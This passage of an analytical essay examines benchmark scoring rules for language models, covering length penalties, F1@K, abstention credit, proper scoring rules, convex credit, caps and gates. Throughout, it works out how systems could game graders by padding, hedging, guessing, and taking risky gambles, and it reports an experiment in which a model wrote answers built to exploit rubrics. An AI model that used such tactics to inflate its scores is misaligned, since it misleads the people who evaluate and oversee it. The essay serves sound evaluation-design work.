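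This formula also gives points to empty answers. An empty answer with an unadjusted score of 0 gets 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard because it is 2,000 characters below the reference length. Giving no bonus to answers shorter than 2,000 characters would fix this. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) keeps the bonus for short answers but leaves any answer with a safety-critical error at 0.

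A fixed penalty per character lets developers calculate when padding is worthwhile. On HealthBench Professional, adding a 300-character passage lowers the score by about 0.9 points, so if the passage targets a 10-point criterion, it raises the expected score whenever it has more than about a 9% chance of meeting that criterion. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tuned to the penalty. Its developers found that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000, and cut the average from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which reduced the penalty by about 4.7 points. The penalty may have been intended to produce this result, provided that the cuts removed nothing a doctor needed.

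Two reasonable corrections for length can also give different results. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of ten agents, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first both before and after a regression adjusted for length. But when the researchers compared only reports of similar length, GLM-5.3 won 60% of its comparisons and Claude Opus 5.5 won 52%.

### A target number of facts

Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model splits an answer into separate facts, discards the irrelevant ones and checks the rest by web search. If S facts are supported and N are not, then

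precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = min(S/K, 1)

and F1@K is their harmonic mean. Up to K supported facts, a longer answer earns more recall. Beyond that, extra facts can only affect precision.

The result depends heavily on K, the target number of supported facts. Suppose one answer has 40 supported facts and no unsupported ones, and another has 150 supported and 50 unsupported. With K = 40, the shorter answer scores 1.0 and the longer one 0.86. Raising K to 64 lowers the shorter answer's score to 0.77 and leaves the longer one's unchanged. Jerry Wei and colleagues set K to 64, the median number of facts in the answers they tested, and to 178, the maximum. Those targets reflect how much the models wrote, which may differ from how much a reader wanted.

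A fixed K also encourages padding on narrow questions. If 20 facts answer a question completely, an answer with exactly those 20 gets an F1@64 of only 0.48. A system can raise that score by adding 44 true, on-topic facts that nobody asked for. Listing the facts each answer should contain, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids this but takes far more work.

### When the longer answer is better

All of these remedies can penalise an answer that is long for good reason. Even the long list of suspects has some value, because a reviewer who trusts it can skip half the program, a benefit that the F1 of 0.18 does not reflect. A random choice of 100 lines out of 200 would include all ten errors less than once in 1,000 tries, so the system must have some ability to locate them.

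When a system lists its answers in order of confidence, scoring the list at several lengths is fairer. *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of finding academic papers, reports precision and F1 for the first 25 and the first 100 results, alongside recall. If a system is more confident in its correct entries, most of them will appear near the top.

Longer reports can also contain more of what an agent found. Huang and colleagues compared what agents retrieved with what they wrote. Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved slightly broader material than Qwen3.8 Max (52.9 against 49.4 on the study's measure of breadth), but its reports were much shorter and left out useful findings. They scored only 33.8 for breadth, against 44.4 for Qwen3.8 Max's reports. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) also found that longer reports met more criteria, and attributes this partly to real differences in information.

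Comparing writers as well as answers can help separate the effect of length from that of completeness. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 exam questions. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. But the configurations that wrote more overall did not score higher, though they should have if the graders rewarded length itself. It is more likely that the longer answers scored higher because they were more complete. However, six configurations are too few to rule out a small reward for length.

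The most direct test is to change the length and grade again. Wang and colleagues added 40% more text to 30 reports, using either irrelevant material or duplicated paragraphs. The estimated gains were between 0 and 1.1 points, although the test could only exclude gains above about 3. Given how scores generally rose with length, one of the graders would have been expected to add about 3 points for that much extra text. By contrast, deleting the passages that answered one question cut the average score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other.

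These results are reassuring about crude padding, but a system optimized to score well would add plausible sentences on the right topic. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. An evaluator could give a model a report and no other information, have it lengthen the report, and check that the additions contain no new facts. Any rise in the score would then be due to padding.

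## Hedging, guessing and admitting uncertainty

A system without a reliable answer to a factual question can list several candidates, guess the most likely one, or answer "I don't know." A scoring rule that discourages one of these responses can easily encourage another.

Suppose a question has one right answer, and a system gives candidate A a 50% chance of being right and candidate B a 30% chance. Its expected score depends on the rule:

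| Scoring rule | Says "A" | Says "A or B" | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if the right answer appears anywhere | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 point for a single right answer, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point divided by the number of candidates named | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 point for a single right answer, −3 for any other answer | −1 | −3 | 0 |

Hedging means giving several candidate answers, or a vague one, so that some reading is right. Pass-fail marking prevents this if the grader insists on a single answer, but not if the grader passes any response that contains the right one. Dividing the point equally among the candidates also removes the advantage of listing several, because the expected score is then the average of their probabilities of being right, which can't exceed the highest of them.

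But pass-fail marking encourages guessing. "I don't know" always earns 0, while an answer with even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. Of the four rules, only the one that deducts points for errors makes it worth admitting uncertainty.

### Zero credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this incentive helps explain why language models still hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. In their account, early training creates the errors because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact it has rarely or never seen, and tests that reward guessing then discourage developers from removing these errors.

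If a grader gives every answer 1 or 0 and always gives 0 to an abstention, abstaining is never the best choice. The system doesn't know which answers the grader will accept, but at least one of the finitely many plausible answers is right, so it must give at least one of them a probability above 0. Guessing that answer has an expected score above 0, which is more than an abstention gets.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under pass-fail marking, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. A system that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays at random would get about three right and outscore a system that admitted ignorance every time.

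*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and has an error rate of more than three-quarters. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

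The 2025 paper examined ten influential evaluations to find out how common such scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

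Ten evaluations from mid-2025 are a small sample, but they include some of the field's best-known tests. The bigger gap is that the proof only identifies the answer with the best expected score, and doesn't show that the tests cause models to guess. Developers do, however, use scores to choose data, algorithms and models.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on questions with checkable answers and varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This gives some support to the claim that changing the scoring rule can change how often a model guesses, at least when the model trains on that rule directly.

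### Charging for errors

The usual remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an error costs L and "I don't know" earns 0. If the system has probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above 0 when p > L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants systems to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold t should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

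At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and one with a 60% chance scores an average of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9 points.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems know the answers to 50 questions out of 100 and have a 30% chance of getting each of the rest right. One guesses and gets 65 right on average, while the other abstains and gets 50. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the guesser's 35 errors subtract 105 points, so it scores −40 and the other system scores 50.

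Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list several Indian entrance exams, an American mathematics competition and earlier versions of the SAT. On a question with m options, a penalty of 1/(m − 1) points makes a random guess worth zero on average. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point. A student who can rule out one of the five gains on average by guessing, because a one-in-four chance of being right is above the break-even chance of one in five.

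Evaluators can create the same incentive by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. This version is easier to explain, because if abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess raises the expected score only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. But a system that abstains on every question then scores 0.75, which looks respectable to readers who don't know the rule. Rescaling each score s to (s − t)/(1 − t) gives that system 0 and restores the penalty of L for errors. This is the same correction as for a trivial baseline, with constant abstention as the baseline.

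Tests of abstention need that baseline too. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as a correct answer, and one of its tests has 100 questions on which the model should always abstain. A program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would score 100% on that test. To guard against this, a separate set of 50 questions includes some that the model can answer. On that set, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on 10% of the answerable questions when told to abstain if unsure.

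Reporting errors and abstentions separately makes both visible. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) sensibly argues that answering fewer questions isn't a failure in itself, and that evaluators should report how many questions a model answers together with its error rate.

### Telling the system what an error costs

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the system will be used. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a system can lose points just for being more or less cautious than the evaluator wanted. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose putting the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric.

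The 2026 paper tested how this affects the incentive to adopt a simple check against hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives each model's average score without and with the check.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
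| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy score (the first column) but helps in all the other columns. A developer who cared about the accuracy score would leave the check out.

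Not all of the results support stating the rule, however. A penalty of 1 makes the check worthwhile even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. When the stated penalty was 0, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers, so the small gains in that column don't measure the effect of a check that makes models abstain.

Stating the rule did change how the models answered. At a penalty of 1 and without the check, all four scored higher when they knew the rule. When the rule was unstated, Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 0.37 and a net score of 0.07, which implies that it got 30% of the questions wrong and abstained on a third. When told that only right answers counted, it scored 0.46. This closed most of its gap with GPT-5 and Grok 4, because much of the gap had reflected its reluctance to guess.

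The models didn't adjust enough, though. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Anthropic has since reported a "net score" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold arguably better than the usual 0, but not right for every use. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold. A model could therefore follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess too often in ordinary conversation.

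### Scoring stated probabilities

With a penalty, an evaluator learns only whether a system's confidence is above a threshold. The evaluator can learn more by asking for the probability itself, but then needs a proper scoring rule, under which the system gets its highest expected score by stating its true probability.

Suppose a system believes that a claim is true with probability p but reports r. Let o be 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. The quadratic rule, which uses the Brier score, is

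s = 1 − (o − r)²

The expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The system controls only the last term, which is smallest when r = p. The honest report is therefore the best one.

A linear rule looks just as reasonable:

s = 1 − |o − r|

Its expected value is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), or (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so the best report is always at one end. If p is above 0.5 the system should report 1, and if p is below 0.5 it should report 0. A system that is 70% sure would get these expected scores:

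| Reported probability | Quadratic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

#### Confidence in one's own answer

Proper scoring rules can still be gamed when the system also chooses the claim it assigns a probability to. If a test scores only the system's confidence in its own answer, the system can give an obviously wrong answer, report a probability of 0 that it is correct, and get a perfect score.

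Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, reports alongside accuracy. This error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the share of its answers that are right. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0. So does a model that gets 30% of its answers right and reports 30% every time, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

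Adding credit for the answer itself removes the trick, and error penalties lead to a natural way of doing so. Suppose the evaluator asks each question at every threshold t from 0 to 1, giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. A system with confidence r answers whenever t is below r. Averaged over all thresholds, it scores

if the answer is right: r + (1 − r²)/2

if the answer is wrong: (1 − r²)/2

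This equals half a point for a right answer plus half the quadratic score. Under this rule, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.5. An honest answer with probability p of being right earns (1 + p²)/2 on average, which is always more.

### When only first place counts

All these rules assume that the goal is the highest expected score. Someone who only wants to come first may do better by taking risks.

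Suppose 20 systems take a test that awards one point for a correct answer and deducts three for an error. Each answers 50 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, so they all tie on 50 points. If the organisers break ties at random, each has a 5% chance of first place. If one system guesses on one more question, with a 50% chance of being right, its expected score falls by a point, but its chance of winning rises from 5% to 50%. The guess is worthwhile if only first place matters, because losing by three points is then no worse than losing by one.

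The same applies to the quadratic rule. If every rival reports 0.7 for a claim, a system that also puts the probability at 0.7 can report 0.8 and outscore them all whenever the claim is true.

A larger penalty wouldn't stop the guess in the first example, because losing by more is no worse for the loser than losing by a little. Treating scores within the margin of error as tied would do more, since a single lucky guess would then gain nothing. Evaluators should also limit how many versions of a system a developer can submit. Otherwise, a developer can submit many risky versions and publish only the best score, benefiting from lucky guesses while hiding the unlucky ones.

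### Contradictions and omissions

In a long answer, a system makes the choice between guessing and silence many times. GAMUT, the benchmark in which Chen and colleagues test whether answers to everyday questions are complete, charges more for a false statement than for a missing one. A language model gives each check on the rubric one of four verdicts. If M checks are met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted, the score is

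s = (M + λP + μC) / (M + P + S + |μ|C)

with λ = 0.5 and μ = −2. The penalty appears in the denominator as well, so a contradiction also counts as two checks and the score can't fall below −1.

Suppose an answer is graded on ten equally important checks. If it meets six and doesn't address the other four, it scores 6/10 = 0.60. If it instead contradicts two of those four, it scores (6 − 4)/(6 + 2 + 4) = 2/12, or 0.17. A plain count of checks met would give both answers 0.60.

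The formula implies a confidence threshold for adding a statement. If an answer has met six checks, with four still missing, one more correct statement raises the score by 0.10, to 0.70, and a false one lowers it by 0.24, to 4/11. Adding the statement therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above about 70%. For an answer that has met no checks, the threshold is about 65%, so the rule discourages guessing slightly less in poor answers.

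The half credit for partly met checks rewards vague answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of an answer that names the right genus of a plant or animal but not the species. In the ten-check example, naming only the genus is certain to add 0.05. If a wrong species counts as a contradiction, naming a species has a higher expected score only when the system is more than about 85% confident in it. A user may want this caution, but a system that stayed vague on every check would score 0.5.

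GAMUT also penalizes only falsehoods that contradict the rubric, so the formula mainly discourages false statements about facts the rubric's writers expected to see.

### Rubrics that punish an honest answer

A rubric can also reward a falsehood directly by treating an unanswerable question as answerable. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by language models do this. Its 169 tasks each call for a firm conclusion but supply documents that don't support one.

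One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage and without hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding any expression of uncertainty, and 20 for the figure 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed, although the absence of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the documents gave no basis for a number scored 36.

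The researchers repeated this procedure with 11 rubric-writing models. For each task, one model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 also checked the exploiting answer against a certificate, a list of what the evidence does and doesn't permit. A rubric failed if the exploiting answer violated the certificate and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

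On 150 tasks, the rubrics' failure rates ranged from 8% (Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini). Ties count as failures, so not every failure means that dishonesty earned more. On 45 tasks selected for their difficulty, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, while reference rubrics that followed the certificates never failed. That suggests the problem lies mainly in the rubrics, although the reference rubrics used information that the models didn't get.

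Asking for better rubrics helped only partly. When the researchers told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, failures on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain, and even that is before correcting for the three comparisons.

The absolute rates are much less certain than the existence of the problem. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, the answers written to exploit them and the scores, and changed only the model that checked the answers against the certificates. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models also flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged, but all three worked from the same certificates and so could share the same mistakes.

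The benchmark includes 48 answerable tasks, many of which resemble the impossible ones, because a rubric that rewarded refusal on every task would otherwise always pass this test. On the answerable tasks, a good rubric has to give a higher score to the confident answer.

### Answers that name several candidates

SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, grades responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that gives both the right answer and a wrong one is incorrect, however carefully it is worded, but a response such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's A" is correct if A is right. Systems therefore can't earn credit by listing candidates, but they also get no credit for expressing the right amount of doubt.

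Newer tests such as DeepSearchQA and GAMUT include questions with more than one correct answer, so they can't reject every list. DeepSearchQA instead discourages extra wrong answers by scoring with F1.

A system can also hedge while abstaining. The stress test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* accepts any output that begins with "ABSTAIN", so a system could abstain and then name its best guess. A grader that reads the whole output would catch this, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the output is an abstention or an answer. If it can count as both, the system gets credit for a right guess and no penalty for a wrong one.

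#### A doctor's list

Doctors often have good reason to name several possibilities. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the evidence so far suggests a 50% chance of muscle strain, 25% of acid reflux, 15% of an inflamed rib joint, 5% of a heart attack and 5% of something else (these numbers are invented). A careful doctor would list all four conditions. The table gives the expected score if the grader later learns the true diagnosis.

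| Scoring rule | Muscle strain only | The four named conditions | 100 conditions, covering everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a single right answer counts | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit if the true condition is listed | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Credit divided by the length of the list | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Up to five conditions allowed, an error costs 3 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −3.00 |
| Quadratic rule on stated probabilities | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.505 |

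The rules that work well for a birthday work badly here. Requiring a single answer gives the careful doctor no credit, and dividing the credit gives the list less than half the score of a bare guess. Requiring a single answer and deducting 3 points for an error would be worse still. No single condition has a 75% chance, so the best strategy would be to say "I don't know" and withhold the useful list. Giving full credit for any list that includes the right condition is too lenient, since it ranks the list of 100 highest.

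Limiting the list to five conditions gives a sensible order, though systems will tend to fill all five places. The quadratic rule avoids an arbitrary limit. For several possibilities it becomes

s = 1 − ½ Σ(rᵢ − oᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the probability given to condition i, and oᵢ is 1 for the true condition and 0 for the others. In the table, the doctor who lists four conditions states the true probabilities, and the one who lists 100 gives each of them 1%. As in the case of a single claim, honest probabilities have the highest expected score.

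Even so, the quadratic rule barely penalizes leaving out the most important item on the list. If the doctor drops heart attack and moves its 5% to muscle strain, the expected score falls by only 0.0025, although one in 20 such patients is having a heart attack. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities but doesn't reflect the harm from missing a condition. The evaluator needs a separate criterion for mentioning heart attack, weighted by the danger to the patient.

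## Gates, caps and credit that rises late

Even if a rubric has a separate criterion for mentioning heart attack, an answer that omits heart attack can make up the lost points elsewhere, because points in a weighted average are interchangeable. If one requirement is indispensable, or if half-finished work should earn much less than half the credit, the evaluator needs a different scoring rule. A gate sets the whole score to 0 if its condition fails. A cap sets a maximum score if an essential criterion fails. Under convex credit, each further correct part earns more than the one before, so most of the points come from finishing the task.

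### Four statements in one question

Vietnam's national high-school graduation exam, which 1.13 million candidates took in 2025, introduced convex credit that year. Some of its questions have four statements, and candidates mark each one true or false. The table compares the official points with those under two other rules.

| Statements judged correctly | Proportional | Vietnam's rule | Pass-fail |
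|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A candidate who flips a coin for each statement has 16 equally likely results. Four of them have one statement right, six have two, four have three and one has all four, so the expected score is

(4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) / 16 ≈ 0.306

The same candidate would average 0.50 under proportional credit and 1/16, or 0.0625, under pass-fail marking.

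One aim of the new format was to discourage guessing. The newspaper Công Thương pointed out that a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of full marks on these questions, compared with 1 in 4 on a four-option question. But a guess earns 0.306 of the available points on average, compared with 0.25 on a four-option question. *Đề thi tốt nghiệp THPT 2025*, an article on a Vietnamese chemistry website, reports that guessing through a whole exam would now earn 1.975 points out of 10 in mathematics and 2.35 in the sciences, down from 2.5. Those reductions come from new short-answer questions, on which a random guess earns nothing. History has no short-answer questions. A guesser there averages 1.5 points on the 24 four-option questions and 1.225 on the four true-false questions, for a total of 2.725, so guessing now earns slightly more than it did before.

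*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on THPT-Ladder, a set of 632 questions from 21 of these exams. Every model scored lower under the official marking rule than under proportional credit, by 0.020 to 0.159 points per four-statement question. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but got all four right on only 81.0% of the questions, so it earned 0.884 points per question instead of the 0.926 it would have earned under proportional credit.

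On the 2025 history exam, the difference moved Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th percentile of 481,293 human candidates to the 77th. Such a small loss can have a large effect because many candidates have similar marks. Marks move in quarter-point steps, and near the middle of the distribution one step shifts a candidate by several percentiles.

The rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged slightly more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B (93.5% against 92.6%) but scored slightly lower per question (0.881 against 0.884), because its errors were spread across more questions.

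### Bunched errors and gambles

Under Vietnam's rule, the first error in a question costs 0.50 points, the second 0.25, the third 0.15 and the fourth 0.10. Four errors cost 2.00 points if they are in different questions but only 1.00 if they are all in the same one. Under proportional credit, they cost 1.00 either way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a model with Sonnet 5's accuracy could earn from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question, depending on how its errors were spread across questions.

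They also tested a trivial baseline that answered "true, true, false, false" to every question. They chose this pattern from the keys to other exams, so it required no knowledge of the exam it was answering. These questions carry 40% of an exam's marks, and the baseline earned between 11.07% and 24.25% of the exam's total marks from them alone. It beat the average for coin flipping on 18 of 20 exams. The pattern was correct for 14.5% of questions, compared with the 6.25% expected from a balanced key. In mathematics, the first statement was true in every question.

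On the 2026 biology exam, the fixed pattern and Qwen3.5-27B both judged 11 of the 16 statements correctly:

| | Statements right in each question | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 1.75 |
| Fixed pattern | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 2.35 |

It is hard to see the higher mark as a sign of more biology. The pattern simply had a more uneven result, and convex credit rewards unevenness. For any convex function f,

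average of f(x) ≥ f(average of x)

which mathematicians call Jensen's inequality. Coin flipping shows the same effect. A candidate who always gets exactly two statements right earns 0.25 per question, while one who flips coins gets two right *on average* and earns 0.306.

An agent that can choose how much risk to take can exploit this. Suppose it has written a program in which three of four parts work. It could submit the program, or attempt a rewrite with a 60% chance of making all four parts work and a 40% chance of breaking all four. The rewrite lowers the expected number of working parts from 3 to 2.4.

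| Rule | Submit now | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Vietnam's rule | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pass-fail | 0 | 0.60 |

The gamble is sensible if nobody can use an incomplete program, but not if each part is useful by itself. An evaluator should therefore choose the curve based on how useful unfinished work would be to the person receiving it. Convex credit suits a proof or a repair better than a list of independent facts.

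The choice of curve has a large effect on scores. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) applied 41 scoring rules to the same exam answers from a German dental school. On true-false questions with five or six statements, the students averaged 0.861 under proportional credit. The average fell to 0.772 when the rule squared the share of correct statements, which is close to Vietnam's rule, and to 0.709 when it cubed the share. Under pass-fail marking it was 0.512, below the school's pass mark of 0.6. A review by Schmidt, Raupach and colleagues (2021) found no consensus on the ideal rule for such questions. Without knowing the rule, a reader can't tell whether students who scored 0.77 got 77% of the statements right or 86%.

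### Caps and gates in a coding benchmark

Convex credit treats all parts of a task alike, so it can't mark one of them as essential. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses caps and gates to do this. The benchmark has 100 change requests for real software, with a median of ten weighted criteria per request. Practising engineers wrote the requests and the graders, which are meant to reflect whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. The researchers work for Toptal, which made the benchmark, so they are assessing their own product.

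If the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and cᵢ is the score on criterion i, an attempt scores

any gate fails: s = 0

all gates pass, but an essential criterion fails: s = min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ)

otherwise: s = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where κ is the cap, for example 0.60. The gates carry no weight. Typical ones are that the project's own tests still pass and that the agent hasn't edited them.

With ten equally weighted criteria, one of them essential, and a cap of 0.60, the rule works like this:

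| Result of the attempt | Weighted sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria met | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine met, essential one missed | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Seven met, essential one missed | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Five met, essential one missed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nine met, but a gate failed | 0.90 | 0 |

The cap doesn't change scores below it. An attempt that meets five criteria but misses the essential one scores 0.50 with or without the cap. An agent that can't do the essential part can still earn full credit for six easier criteria, and any trick that raises a score from 0.2 to 0.5 works as well as before.

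The cap also gives little reason to work on the essential criterion early. Meeting it adds 0.40 to the score of an attempt that has met the other nine criteria, but only 0.10 to one that has met five others. An evaluator who wants to discourage easy points has to lower the cap, and a cap of 0 is a gate.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) introduces a tool for finding failures in records of agents' work, and the tool's cap depends on the failure. It takes a weighted average of its checks but limits the result to the lowest score on any critical check, so an agent that scores 0.3 on a critical check can get at most 0.3 overall. This closes much of the gap below a fixed cap, but only if the grader can score critical checks by degree, because the cap is the same as a gate when those checks can only pass or fail.

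#### What partial credit added

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Four of them (Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, while their graded scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. The full-credit rates are low partly because the researchers chose the final tasks to be difficult for current models.

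The graded score put Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three models, with a lead of 6.5 percentage points over Qwen 3.8 Max (95% interval 3.0 to 11.0). The others remained statistically indistinguishable. Partial credit therefore separated one weak model from the rest, though less finely than the range of scores might suggest.

Caps lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and gates set the scores of 80 runs to 0. In total, caps removed more than four times as many points as gates. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, the average loss from a failed gate was 0.00, because those runs had met practically none of the weighted criteria.

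### A bonus for finishing

An older way to favour complete solutions is to add a bonus. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, tested agents on 175 office and programming tasks in a simulated software company. They divided each task into checkpoints and scored it by

s = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × F

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With ten equal checkpoints, each of the first nine adds 0.05 and the last adds 0.55.

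The best model tested, Google's now superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. The score is the average of the completion rate and the share of checkpoint points earned, so the model must have earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned about 26% of the points on average.

The bonus halves the value of every point an agent earns without finishing, whereas a cap of 0.60 doesn't affect scores below 0.60. But the penalty for missing a checkpoint is the same for essential and minor ones, so an agent that passes nine out of ten scores 0.45 whichever one it misses. The bonus also raises the gain from using a trick to pass the last missing checkpoint from 0.10 to 0.55.

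The published results of ExpertCrowd-SWE allow these rules to be compared on the same runs. The table's third column adds back the points each model lost to caps and gates, and the last column applies Xu and colleagues' formula to the published scores and full-credit rates.

| Model | Published score | Without caps and gates | Full-credit rate | With a completion bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 47.0 |
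| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 66.6 | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 48.9 | 8.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 41.6 | 3.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 34.7 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 17.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 35.1 | 1.0 | 16.6 |

The top four models keep their order under every rule. Vrdoljak and colleagues say that the whole ranking would stay the same without caps and gates, but by their own figures Grok 4.6 would move from last place to fifth. This change doesn't mean much, because the bottom three are effectively tied, but which of them comes last depends on the rule.

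They also say that caps and gates lower the strongest models' scores the most. This is true of Claude Opus 5.5, which lost 3.7 points, but Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra both lost 2.9 points.

### Testing a grader with known solutions

Rules with caps and gates have more ways to go wrong than a plain average, so evaluators need to test them on solutions whose correct score they already know. Vrdoljak and colleagues require three such tests for every task:

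- The engineer's own reference solution must score 1.00, with every criterion passing.
- The untouched code must score 0, with every criterion failing.
- An inert change, which only adds comments, must also score 0, with every criterion failing.

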